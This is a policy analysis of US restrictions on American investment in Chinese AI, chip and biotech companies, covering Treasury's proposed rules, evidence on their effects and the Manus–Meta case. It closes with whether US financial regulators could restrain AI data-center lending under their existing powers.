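The proposed activities WilmerHale lists include using biological systems to make dangerous toxins, explosives or propellants, and a court would easily see the military connection there. The list also includes brain-computer interfaces, even noninvasive ones; "novel or high-performance" materials, such as self-repairing coatings; biofuels; and nearly every kind of pharmaceutical compound, including vaccines and antibody treatments.

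Treasury's reasons, as Wiley quotes them, include biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, harm to American supply chains, and the growth of domestic industries with military or surveillance uses in countries of concern. The statute concerns what the other country's forces and spies can do. Supply-chain harm is a separate worry, though a real one, because a country that depends on its rival for antibiotics is vulnerable.

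Treasury could reply that healthy soldiers are a military capability and that armies need fuel. But on that reading, almost any useful industry would qualify, including farming, and the test would no longer limit anything. The ban on investing in makers of ordinary drugs and biofuels is therefore open to a serious challenge, unlike the part on toxins and explosives.

Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to begin by requiring notice of biotechnology investments and to ban them in a few niches at most, because officials had long said they did not know how to define the sensitive parts of the field. Instead, Treasury proposed broad bans, mostly without technical parameters. Starting with notices would have been easier to defend as less burdensome, and Treasury would have learned which companies mattered before banning investment in them.

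Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that the proposed ban would not cover drug licensing. An American drugmaker could still pay a Chinese company for the rights to sell a new cancer drug but could not buy shares in that company, even though the licensing payment might fund the same laboratory as a share purchase. Rhodium Group says Treasury is concerned that American drugmakers could lose access to Chinese discoveries while European rivals kept it, which helps explain why licensing was left out. Treasury could still restrict licensing later, because Congress allowed it to add new types of deal and the Act's exception for secondary contracts does not protect contracts that transfer technology.

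**Companies on government lists.** The proposal would turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one if the company appears on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, or on a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. According to Rhodium Group, the same would apply if only one of the company's affiliates or subsidiaries appears. Part 850 already does this with several other lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

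The proposal fits the statute least well here. Treasury may ban deals in a prohibited technology, which it defines by "technical parameters", and a factory's ownership is not a technical parameter. For example, a company that packages ordinary chips for washing machines might belong to a group on the 1260H list. Its work is notifiable, because Treasury may require notice for any semiconductor technology. But a ban would require the work to count as "advanced", and having a listed parent does not make the chips more advanced.

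Other parts of the Act make the difficulty worse. In the sanctions subtitle, Congress gave the President the power to restrict investment in particular defense and surveillance companies. It also asked the President to report every two years on whether companies on the 1260H list, the Entity List and three other lists belonged on a separate list of companies whose securities Americans may not buy (provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments*, 2025). Members who wanted a 1260H listing to trigger a ban automatically could have written that into the same law.

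Treasury has two decent replies. Congress knew that Part 850 used lists in this way and told Treasury to amend or streamline the existing rules, without objecting to the practice. If that argument fails, Treasury can rely on IEEPA, which lets the President ban the acquisition of Chinese shares whatever the company makes. Treasury would be safest basing this part of the rule on both statutes and saying so. Even then, any defect in the listing would also be a defect in the ban, and the Hesai ruling showed that the Defense Department does not always follow a fair procedure.

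The change would make little difference to AI companies, because the proposal would ban investment in them anyway. It would mostly affect makers of ordinary chips and some computing equipment.

Rhodium Group lists high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI processors need), radiation-hardened chips, and optical components that carry data between processors among the proposed bans. Treasury should be able to show that most of these are advanced. The proposals would also extend the rules on compound semiconductors, which combine several elements, to silicon carbide. Silicon carbide chips are common in electric cars, so an opponent could fairly ask which of them count as "advanced". The proposed duty to report deals involving all other chips, including testing and assembly, has a firm legal basis because the Act doesn't require Treasury to show that a technology is advanced before requiring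 notice.

### What happens next

In early December 2026, the proposal was open for comment until December 7, and Treasury had not issued a final rule. The Associated Press quotes Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, calling the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process".

China's Commerce Ministry objected within two days. It expressed "grave concern", argued that the rules broke with an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and reserved the right to respond, according to *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (闫, 2026). If the two governments reach a wider trade deal, the optional bans are the part of the program that Treasury could concede without asking Congress.

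The statutory deadline falls 96 days after the comment period closes. That is tight but realistic, since Treasury took about twelve weeks to finalize Part 850 after comments closed in 2024. Missing the deadline would probably have few legal consequences. Agencies do not normally lose a power by using it late, and it is hard to think of anyone with both the standing and the motive to sue, since few investors want more paperwork. Part 850 would stay in force in the meantime. Treasury also proposes to keep applying it to deals made while it was in force, so an investor who failed to report a purchase in 2025 could still face a fine after Part 851 replaces it.

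## Have the restrictions kept American money out of Chinese AI?

American investors had already cut back sharply on Chinese start-ups before the outbound program began, and no one has shown how much of any later decline the program caused. Some American money still reaches Chinese AI companies legally, mainly through listed shares. Chinese AI has not visibly slowed. These points need separate evidence, because investment can fall for reasons unrelated to a rule, and a rule can block every deal it covers without slowing AI research.

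### How much American money was there?

In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the most useful count of American investment from before the program. Using Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, CSET counted 167 American investors in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, or 17 percent of all the deals those companies made.

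The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, which was 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in those years. That total includes money from non-American investors in the deals, and CSET could not determine the American portion. If Americans supplied a fifth of the $40.2 billion, for example, they provided about 7 percent of Chinese AI funding. Chinese investors were dominant even then, and 92 percent of the deals without an American participant had only Chinese investors.

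Funding rounds that included an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with roughly $37 million for the rest. The gap is equally consistent with President Biden's argument that a well-known American investor attracts other money and with American funds choosing companies that would have raised a lot anyway. The timing of the American deals does support the program's design, because 91 percent of them came at venture capital stages, when a young company has the most use for advice and introductions.

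Much of this money had left before Part 850 took effect. American venture investment in China across all industries fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to figures from PitchBook, another deal database, that Reuters published in August 2023. Other foreign investors were leaving too. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023. Funds that raise and invest dollars received nearly 14 percent of the money raised for Chinese venture capital in 2021 but barely 1 percent by early 2025.

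These later figures show that foreign venture capital was falling steeply years before Treasury could penalize anyone. None of them isolates American investment in AI companies, so they don't show what American AI investors have done since January 2025.

### Did the rule cause the decline?

Wang argues that Biden's August 2023 order sped up the retreat before its rules took effect, because many international firms split off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left China in anticipation.

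Even before the order, in June 2023, the American venture capital firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HSG. Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025) links the split to scrutiny from the House committee on China. Political pressure can evidently change what investors do without a regulation, although Sequoia could also see that restrictions were likely.

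Investors had other reasons to leave China. Wang describes how financial rules from 2018 cut off the largest source of private Chinese venture money, and how a crackdown on technology companies in 2021 began with a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba. Regulators then pulled the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps from app stores around the time of its New York listing, and DiDi had to delist. Chinese companies also risked removal from US exchanges under an American auditing law. A venture capital fund profits by selling its stake, often through a stock market listing, so these events made Chinese start-ups less attractive regardless of what Treasury allowed. Chen and Gao (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*, describe American institutions moving their money to Southeast Asia and India.

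The AI boom, by contrast, encouraged investment. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the month Part 850 took effect, and interest in Chinese AI companies jumped. American investment could therefore have stayed level even if the rule prevented a large increase.

A convincing study would need a comparison group, and no published study of this program appears to have one. Suppose American deals with Chinese AI companies fell from 100 a year to 40, while deals with Chinese consumer-goods companies fell from 100 to 60. General disillusionment with China would probably explain the loss of 40 deals in each industry, and the rule might explain the other 20 lost in AI. But if European investors, who did not have to obey the rule, showed the same gap between the industries, the cause of the gap would probably be something about AI itself.

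Even this design would understate the rule's effect when a firm closes its Beijing office because of the rule. The firm then stops funding Chinese consumer companies too, so the comparison group also shrinks.

Investors' contracts are the most direct sign that the rule changed behavior. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law-firm briefing, reports that since the program took effect, pension funds and other institutions have questioned venture capital firms about their exposure to China, and the firms have in turn told start-ups with Chinese origins to restructure if they want American money. Some contracts require key staff to leave China. Others require the company to stop serving Chinese customers, for instance by blocking Chinese internet addresses, or to buy back the investor's shares if regulators act against it.

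Fear of regulators, rather than falling valuations or blocked stock listings, would explain a demand that a start-up give up its home market. But Morgan Lewis doesn't say how many contracts include such a demand, and a law firm hears mostly from clients with regulatory problems. The program has probably deterred some private American investment, but the larger drop in investment came before the program.

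### What 100 notices reveal

The only official count comes from the U.S. Treasury Department, which reported in its October 2026 proposal that it had received about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in roughly 21 months, or about 57 a year. The notifications came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

The cost analysis for the 2024 rule used a far higher number. The U.S. Treasury Department found about 318 American deals with Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies in PitchBook's data for 2021 to 2023, an average of 106 a year. It tripled that average to allow for missing deals, giving an estimate of about 318 a year, and assumed that all of them would require a notice. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Notifications*, the paperwork estimate for the same rule, projected filings from around 180 entities a year.

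| | Per year | Over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| American deals in PitchBook's data, 2021–2023 average | 106 | 186 |
| Notices assumed in the 2024 cost analysis | 318 | 557 |
| Notices received | About 57 | About 100 |

Treasury therefore received less than a fifth of the notices assumed in its cost analysis. Treasury called that assumption a "theoretical maximum upper bound", so the gap doesn't show that the program stopped the other deals. It expected some of the 318 deals to fall outside the rules and others to be illegal, and neither kind produces a notice. The average before tripling is a fairer comparison, and the notices come to a little over half of it. But that average includes 2021, a boom year, and deals that Part 850 now bans.

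The 100 notices could also represent many fewer than 100 deals. Laura Black, a partner at the law firm White & Case, told Foreign Investment Watch that each American investor in a funding round must file separately. If four American funds buy into one start-up together, Treasury receives four notices. A single convertible note can also produce two notices.

Some investments may also have gone unreported. Amidi filed nothing until Treasury found its deal, and Treasury says it has been monitoring other investments that may have been banned or that nobody reported. It has not said how many.

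The count leaves out deals that investors considered and dropped, so it doesn't show whether the program stopped a few deals or most of them. Treasury would have received 57 notices whether Americans had wanted to make 60 reportable investments a year or 200. Treasury also has no earlier count for comparison, because nobody had to file before 2025, and it hasn't published the amounts invested or the split between chips and AI.

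Treasury has more information than it has published. By May 2025, its staff were asking venture capital and private equity firms about particular deals, including whether the firms had considered the outbound rules before investing. The answers would show whether the rules changed investment decisions, which can't be determined from a count of notices.

### Listed shares

Two of China's best-known developers of language models, Z.ai and MiniMax, began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each raised more than half a billion dollars. Americans can buy listed shares in both, although buying a private stake in Z.ai would be illegal. Purchases of listed shares don't appear in Treasury's notices or the venture capital databases. If an American investor sold a private stake in one Chinese AI company and bought listed shares in another, the available figures would show only a decline in American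 investment.

People who want the program to cover listed shares have a good argument that the current rules are inconsistent. The government considers Z.ai dangerous enough to restrict what American companies may export to it, but lets American savers finance it. Money from a stock market listing pays for chips and engineers just as venture capital does. Later trading also helps the company, because a high share price lets it raise more money from the same number of new shares and makes its stock more valuable as pay for new engineers.

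But developers probably benefit little from ordinary trading. Someone who buys Z.ai shares on the exchange pays the previous owner, not Z.ai. If American demand raised a developer's share price by 5 percent and the developer then sold $500 million of new shares, it would gain about $24 million from the higher price, or less if buyers from other countries would have replaced the Americans. A ban on American purchases would impose costs on index funds and ordinary savers. One commenter on the 2024 rule asked Treasury not to disrupt the daily management of global portfolios of listed securities.

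Biden's order emphasized the risk from the expertise that American investors provide. If the money itself is also dangerous, the bans on private deals do less good than their supporters hope. Newly issued shares would then deserve stricter treatment than existing shares traded on an exchange, because the company gets the cash from new shares. The COINS Act's exception for listed securities leaves Treasury limited room to treat the two differently.

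### Manus and the move to Singapore

A company can also reduce its ties to China. In March 2025 Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The next month the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which had already taken money from HSG and the Chinese technology group Tencent.

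Within weeks, Treasury asked Benchmark about the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Republican senators said that Benchmark was in effect helping the Chinese government, and rival investors also criticized the firm. Delian Asparouhov of the venture capital firm Founders Fund said, "You’re just investing into your enemy," according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025).

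That summer, Manus laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. Rhodium Group says this move made it difficult for Treasury to justify its review. That explanation is incomplete. Morgan Lewis places the American funding after the move, but in May 2025 Foreign Investment Watch described Manus as a company headquartered in Beijing that had already received the money. The Beijing headquarters alone would have made Manus Chinese under Part 850. Manus's reliance on other developers' models was probably a bigger obstacle to justifying the review. Treasury has announced no penalty over the deal.

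On December 29, 2025, Meta acquired Manus for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the companies to undo the sale, which the American government had not done. Morgan Lewis calls this the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review of foreign investment to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The NDRC disregarded Manus's registration in Singapore and considered where the engineers had developed the technology and how it had left China.

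By June, HSG, Tencent and another early investor, ZhenFund, were joining a $2 billion buyback of Manus from Meta, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition, as part of its return to independence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

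American money therefore reached a Chinese-founded AI company after the program began, with no known penalty. Critics can fairly call that a leak, but the same events offer a better argument for the program. Manus gave up much of its Chinese business and moved its core team abroad, and American investors' worries about exposure to China push companies to do that. If the aim is to keep advanced AI out of the Chinese military's reach, a laboratory that leaves China is a better result than one that stays and takes Chinese money. The NDRC's order suggests that Beijing also saw the departure as a loss.

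After the NDRC's order, fewer founders will be able to follow Manus. Morgan Lewis thinks the order could also strengthen Treasury's position, because a company that Beijing can still command looks more Chinese. That goes a little far, since the COINS Act's new test concerns directing a company's management, which is different from stopping its sale. Investors would still be unwise to assume that a Singapore address puts a company outside the restrictions.

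### Who replaces American investors?

Chinese government funds have replaced much of the money. Wang reports that state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture capital funds in 2024, when private fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade. In January 2025 two Chinese ministries created a fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI, including early-stage companies. From 2015 to 2021, Chinese AI deals with an American participant totaled an average of $5.7 billion a year, including the money from other investors in those rounds. The new fund will spread its spending over several years, so it does not match that yearly average by itself. Less than a year later, the government launched another fund of 100 billion yuan for start-ups in AI and other priority industries.

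A single American investor may matter little in Chinese robotics. Chinese start-ups that combine AI with physical machines raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 rounds in the first nine months of 2025, according to Wang. Amidi's fund put about $92,000 into one such company that April. Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, raised nearly 1 billion yuan after a Chinese ministry declared the field a priority in 2023. Its backers included Tencent, Alibaba, and state funds from Shenzhen and Beijing.

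State money comes with conditions that American venture capital usually lacks. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals give the investor the right to sell its stake back to the company, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a date for going public. The founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of them. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results they can report before they leave, so a fund with a nominal life of 15 to 20 years can demand returns within three to five. Many officials also require a company to invest in their area in return for funding.

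A founder who could lose a home over a missed deadline is likely to choose a safe product over a risky research project. This is the best evidence that American investors are hard to replace, and it comes from Wang, who doubts that the rule will change much but accepts that it cuts off the advice and networks that Biden described. Chinese AI loses investors who can wait longer and will accept more failure. No one has measured how much that slows research.

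Investors from third countries can also supply some of that. In 2024 Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million funding round for Z.ai, then called Zhipu, according to the Financial Times. The U.S. Treasury Department conceded in its 2024 rule that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace Americans in banned deals. It did not estimate how often, because it considered any figure speculative.

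### What allies have done

Treasury is trying to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules. It wrote in 2024 that it wanted allies to act so that foreign capital and expertise would not "merely fill investment gaps" left by American investors. One commenter objected that Part 850's exception for countries with comparable controls would give foreign competitors an advantage unless those countries' rules were as strict as the American ones. Treasury replied that the exception would benefit American investors by allowing deals that the rule would otherwise restrict.

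Allies have mostly studied the problem. On January 15, 2025, the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that EU countries review their investors' deals outside the EU in chips, AI and quantum technology, including deals going back to January 2021, and report by June 30, 2026. It does not ask governments to stop any investment. Britain told investors in 2024 that its existing law on national security and acquisitions could sometimes apply to investments abroad. Taiwan is much stricter and has controlled its companies' investment in mainland China for decades.

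A fund in Paris therefore has far more freedom to invest in a Chinese AI start-up than one in California. Gathering information is a reasonable start for European governments, which knew even less about these investments than the US government did, but it doesn't stop European investors from replacing American ones in the meantime. Rhodium Group expects the US government to use the security provisions in recent trade deals to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules.

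### China's limits on American money

The Chinese government may keep out more American capital than the US government does. Chinese officials have told leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money unless they have clearance, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. China has also widened travel restrictions on top AI researchers at private companies and pushed AI firms to use companies incorporated on the mainland.

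China's new regulations on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. They let the government review, restrict, undo and penalize overseas deals by Chinese investors that involve national security, technology or data, according to XBMA's legal memo *China's New Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The rules can also apply when the company being sold isn't Chinese, if technology, intellectual property or key staff move abroad. A founder who wants to leave China as Manus did now has to expect a review first.

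FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, interprets the rules as an economic weapon. It argues that linking investment controls to export controls gives Beijing legal cover to pressure the United States, with critical minerals as one possible target. That is plausible, but the Manus order suggests that Beijing also has a simpler motive, to keep Chinese technology in China.

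These measures complicate both sides' arguments about the American program. If Beijing is willing to turn away American investors, it presumably thinks its AI companies can manage without them, which supports those who say other funding can replace American money. But The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes the plan as a way to keep American money, and the expertise and "strategic access" that come with it, out of national champions unless the state oversees it. By that account, investment lets Americans see inside Chinese companies, and the American ban voluntarily gives that up.

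From 2026 on, China's restrictions also make it harder to tell whether the American rules are keeping money out. If an American fund drops a deal with Moonshot, either government's rules could be the reason.

### Has Chinese AI slowed?

The wide use of Chinese models is hard to reconcile with an industry short of money. In February 2026, they processed more text than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to Wang. A month later, Chinese models with published weights accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and had overtaken American ones. Use is only a rough guide to capability, since a cheap model can be popular without being the best.

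Chinese AI might have advanced even faster with American investors, though nobody can test this. DeepSeek, however, became China's most prominent AI laboratory with money from a Chinese hedge fund. If Chinese developers fall behind, American limits on chip exports will be a more likely cause than limits on investment, because a laboratory can find another investor more easily than another supplier of the most advanced chips.

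Supporters can defend the restrictions without showing that they slowed the whole industry. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the Associated Press that capital "can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". The Chinese government can compel private companies to share technology with its armed forces, so an American investor who helps a start-up succeed may unknowingly help them too. The House committee on China reported in February 2024 that five American venture capital firms had invested more than $3 billion in Chinese AI and chip companies. One of those firms, GGV Capital, had backed Megvii, a face-recognition company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

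The committee's findings show that American firms funded Megvii, a surveillance company, but Megvii also had large Chinese backers and might have built just as much without the American money. The same investment could be decisive for a small start-up with no other serious offers, and a government doesn't need certainty before it forbids its citizens to help a rival's military. These are good reasons to ban the most sensitive deals, but much weaker reasons for the flat ban that Treasury now proposes.

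Critics reply that the restrictions harm the United States and take little from China. The American investor gives up a profitable deal, and a fund from Shenzhen or Riyadh buys the same shares. The United States may also lose knowledge. Economists led by Ufuk Akcigit studied foreign companies that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, and found evidence that the investors learned from the start-ups. If the same is true of investors in Chinese start-ups, a ban removes one way for Americans to follow Chinese research.

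The loss is more one-sided in some deals than in others, but the present rule does not distinguish between them. In a crowded robotics round full of state money, an American ban does the start-up almost no harm. It does more harm when the American would have been the first investor with a strong reputation and was willing to wait ten years for a return.

Wang thinks investment restrictions target the wrong constraint, because Chinese AI companies have plenty of funding but too few paying customers at home. They need to sell abroad, as Chinese electric car makers did when competition at home became too intense. Wang therefore suggests that governments that want to slow these companies limit their access to foreign markets, which the outbound program has no power to do.

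## Can financial-stability regulators restrain AI investment under their existing powers?

Far more American money goes into AI at home than into the foreign companies the outbound program covers, and companies building AI data centers now borrow much of what they spend. Financial regulators have broad powers over lending, so they could make AI projects more expensive to finance without a new law. They would have to justify the limit by the losses the lending could cause, even if the technology itself were dangerous. A lending rule also would not stop a company that pays for its data centers out of profits.

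Suppose a large American bank plans to lend $100 million to a developer building a data center in Ohio. An AI laboratory has agreed to rent the building and will train its next model there. An official who wanted to stop the loan because the model might be dangerous would need a legal power that applies.

### What bank regulators can do

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) oversees the holding companies that own most large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees many state banks.

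Their strongest tool is the capital requirement. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, including past profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with the value of each asset multiplied by a *risk weight*. The Ohio loan would normally have a weight of 100 percent, so it would count in full.

A 1983 law on international lending lets each banking agency set whatever minimum capital it considers "necessary or appropriate" for a bank's circumstances. In 1991, Congress required risk-based capital rules to account for concentrated lending. Neither law requires a crisis before the agencies act. To raise the risk weight on data-center loans, the agencies would publish a draft rule, take comments and present evidence that these loans are riskier than their current weight reflects. There is precedent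 for a higher weight, since US rules already apply 150 percent to most overdue loans and to some construction loans on commercial property.

The Fed can also make the largest banks hold an extra capital buffer of up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets when it judges that risks to the financial system are meaningfully above normal. Because the buffer applies to a bank's whole business, using it against data centers would also raise the cost of lending to everyone else.

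Lending limits stop a bank from depending too much on one borrower. A national bank usually may not lend one borrower more than 15 percent of its capital, and the OCC may set different limits for particular categories of loans. The Fed generally bars a very large bank from having more than 25 percent of its core capital at risk in one outside company, and it may lower that limit to reduce risks to financial stability. Under the 25 percent limit, a bank with $200 billion of core capital could still have $50 billion at risk in a single AI company. It could also lend to ten property developers that all depend on rent from the same AI laboratory, although for its largest exposures it must consider whether borrowers depend on each other so heavily that they should count as one.

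Supervisors also publish *guidance*, which describes the lending practices they expect. In 2006 the three agencies told banks to expect closer scrutiny if their construction loans reached 100 percent of their capital. They could issue similar guidance on data-center loans without making a formal finding. But a bank can ignore guidance without breaking the law.

A regulator can order a particular bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, but it has to show something wrong with the bank's own conduct, such as careless checks on borrowers. A well-secured loan to a laboratory with alarming research plans would not qualify as such a practice.

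### What the Financial Stability Oversight Council can do

Banks, insurers, and private credit funds (which lend investors' money directly to companies) all finance data centers. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 because some observers blamed gaps between regulators for the failure to respond to threats before the 2008 crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its other voting members include the heads of the main financial agencies.

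According to FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), one of the Council's purposes is to identify risks to financial stability, including those that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". The Council can therefore study AI construction even though technology companies are not financial firms, but its powers to act are narrower.

The Council can *designate* a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Fed. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must find that financial stability could be threatened by the company's distress or by its size, activities or links to other firms. At least 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets must also be tied to financial activities. A large private credit firm could meet that test, but an AI laboratory or a cloud-computing company could not.

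Designation is also hard to defend in court. In 2016 a federal judge overturned the designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the Council had not considered the cost to the company. None of the four companies the Council designated in its early years was still designated by the end of 2018. According to FSOC (2025), Treasury staff briefed members at the Council's December 2025 meeting on possible changes to the guidance that governs these decisions.

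The Council's other main power is to recommend that regulators apply stricter standards to a financial activity or prohibit it. It must find that the activity could spread serious credit or liquidity problems among financial firms or markets, and it must consider the cost to long-term economic growth. If it decided that loans secured by AI chips were spreading risk through the system, for example, it could ask the bank agencies to limit them. The Council could not force the agencies to adopt the standard, but each would have 90 days to adopt it or explain in writing why it had not.

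Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also runs the outbound program, so he has authority over both kinds of restraint. But he cannot use the Council to block the Ohio loan on the grounds that the laboratory's model might be dangerous.

### What regulators have said about AI debt

On November 13, 2026, the Fed published its first close look at how companies are paying for data centers. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This borrowing made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

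Seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. Over $1 trillion was for leases that had not started. Most of the rest was for contracts that require payment whether or not the company uses the service, and for guarantees to cover the loss if equipment falls below an agreed value. The Fed cautioned that these figures are not directly comparable with debt. A developer can use a lease signed by a company with excellent credit to borrow money it could not have raised alone, so the stronger company may bear losses that its balance sheet does not show.

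The Fed put the largest banks' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total includes rich technology companies and electric utilities, so it greatly overstates the amount at serious risk. It may also miss some risk. Several Fed policymakers worried in October that supervisors' data do not fully capture bank lending to private credit funds and other nonbank lenders, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). Banks' credit commitments to other financial institutions had passed $2.8 trillion by the second quarter, though only part of that supports AI.

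Officials became more worried during 2026, though to different degrees. In April the IMF, which advises governments but does not regulate American banks, noted that some AI companies relied increasingly on *circular financing*, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that spends the money on its chips. The IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have a modest effect on stability at that point. ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount* reports that by the summer Tobias Adrian, who runs the IMF's capital markets department, was warning of leverage (the use of borrowed money, which magnifies losses) among both AI borrowers and the investors who fund them.

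John Williams, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in August that the companies doing the borrowing had high earnings and that he was "not as worried" about financial stability, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). By the autumn, 20 of the 23 financial professionals in a New York Fed survey named AI as a leading risk to the system, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. The change was large, though the survey is small and measures opinion.

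European central banks found the growing connections between lenders and AI companies at least as troubling as the amount of debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to another. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to judge. If a chipmaker funds its customers' purchases, lenders may mistake those sales for evidence that the customers can repay their loans.

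The Fed's published response has mostly been to measure the risk. Its annual stress test covers large banks' exposures, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had begun modeling AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints. The Fed also concluded, in the same report that described the debt, that the banking sector was "sound and resilient overall". A bank challenging a strict new rule on AI lending would cite that conclusion in court. The Fed could answer that capital rules exist to keep banks sound, so it can act before they weaken.

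FSOC's priorities have moved away from new limits. Bessent said in December 2025 that the Council would treat economic growth and economic security as the foundations of financial stability, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Oversight Council meets, prioritizes reducing burdens and technological risks* (2025). In a letter the previous month, a group of House members asked the Council to convene a working group on AI investment and brief them within 90 days (Office of Rep. Foster, 2025). The Council had an AI working group by its December meeting.

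Britain's Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that watches the whole financial system, can require extra capital for lending to particular sectors, including commercial property and other financial firms. But it must also by law support the government's aims for growth and employment, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. It kept its general buffer at 2 percent the following April, according to RegAlert's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). Neither decision restricts lending for AI, and the first gives banks more room to lend.

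### How the two kinds of restraint differ

| | Security-based restraint (the outbound program) | Stability-based restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep American capital and help from strengthening an adversary | Keep lenders and the financial system able to absorb losses |
| Required finding | The technology is in a listed sector or enables military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities | The lending could cause losses that a bank or the system could not safely absorb |
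| Target | US persons who invest in covered foreign companies | Banks and designated nonbank financial companies |
| Instrument | Ban or compulsory notice | Capital requirement, lending limit, guidance or recommendation |
| Condition for lifting it | Treasury no longer sees a need for the ban, or the law expires | Lenders can absorb the likely losses |

The last row matters most to anyone who hopes to slow AI through bank regulation. Suppose regulators limit data-center lending because developers have weak credit and banks have lent them too much. A year later, the banks have raised more capital and sold part of the loans, and a technology company with excellent credit has guaranteed the developers' rent. The regulators should now relax the limit. Even if the laboratories have spent the year building much more dangerous models, that is not a reason to keep it.

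Dodd-Frank requires the Council to reconsider every designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the test. The Council may also tell regulators that an activity no longer needs the stricter standards the Council recommended.

Conversely, if AI turned out to be harmless but unprofitable, laboratories would struggle to pay their rent, and a stability regulator would have good reason to tighten lending.

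A stability limit also has no effect on a project that needs no lender. In a January letter to Bessent, senators cited estimates that AI and technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028, about $1.4 trillion of it from their own cash (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Even if regulators cut off all outside funding, almost half of the spending could still go ahead. Large companies might also cut dividends or other projects to replace some of the missing money.

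Regulators could not cut off all the outside money. The riskier parts of data-center debt often end up with life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit vehicles. Bank capital rules don't apply to a pension fund that buys Oracle's bonds.

The companies that can most easily avoid a lending limit are also among those that can afford the largest training runs. Alphabet can pay for a data center from its advertising revenue, while a small data-center developer with one tenant depends on its bank. A limit on risky lending would therefore affect the weakest borrowers first, which is the right result for bank regulation but poorly suited to restraining the most capable AI.

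### What a higher capital requirement would cost

A capital requirement changes the price of a loan. Suppose the bank must have capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and that shareholders' money costs it 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. Regulators then raise the risk weight on the Ohio loan from 100 to 150 percent.

- Capital needed before: $100 million × 100% × 10% = $10 million
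- Capital needed after: $100 million × 150% × 10% = $15 million
- Extra cost: $5 million × 5% = $250,000 a year

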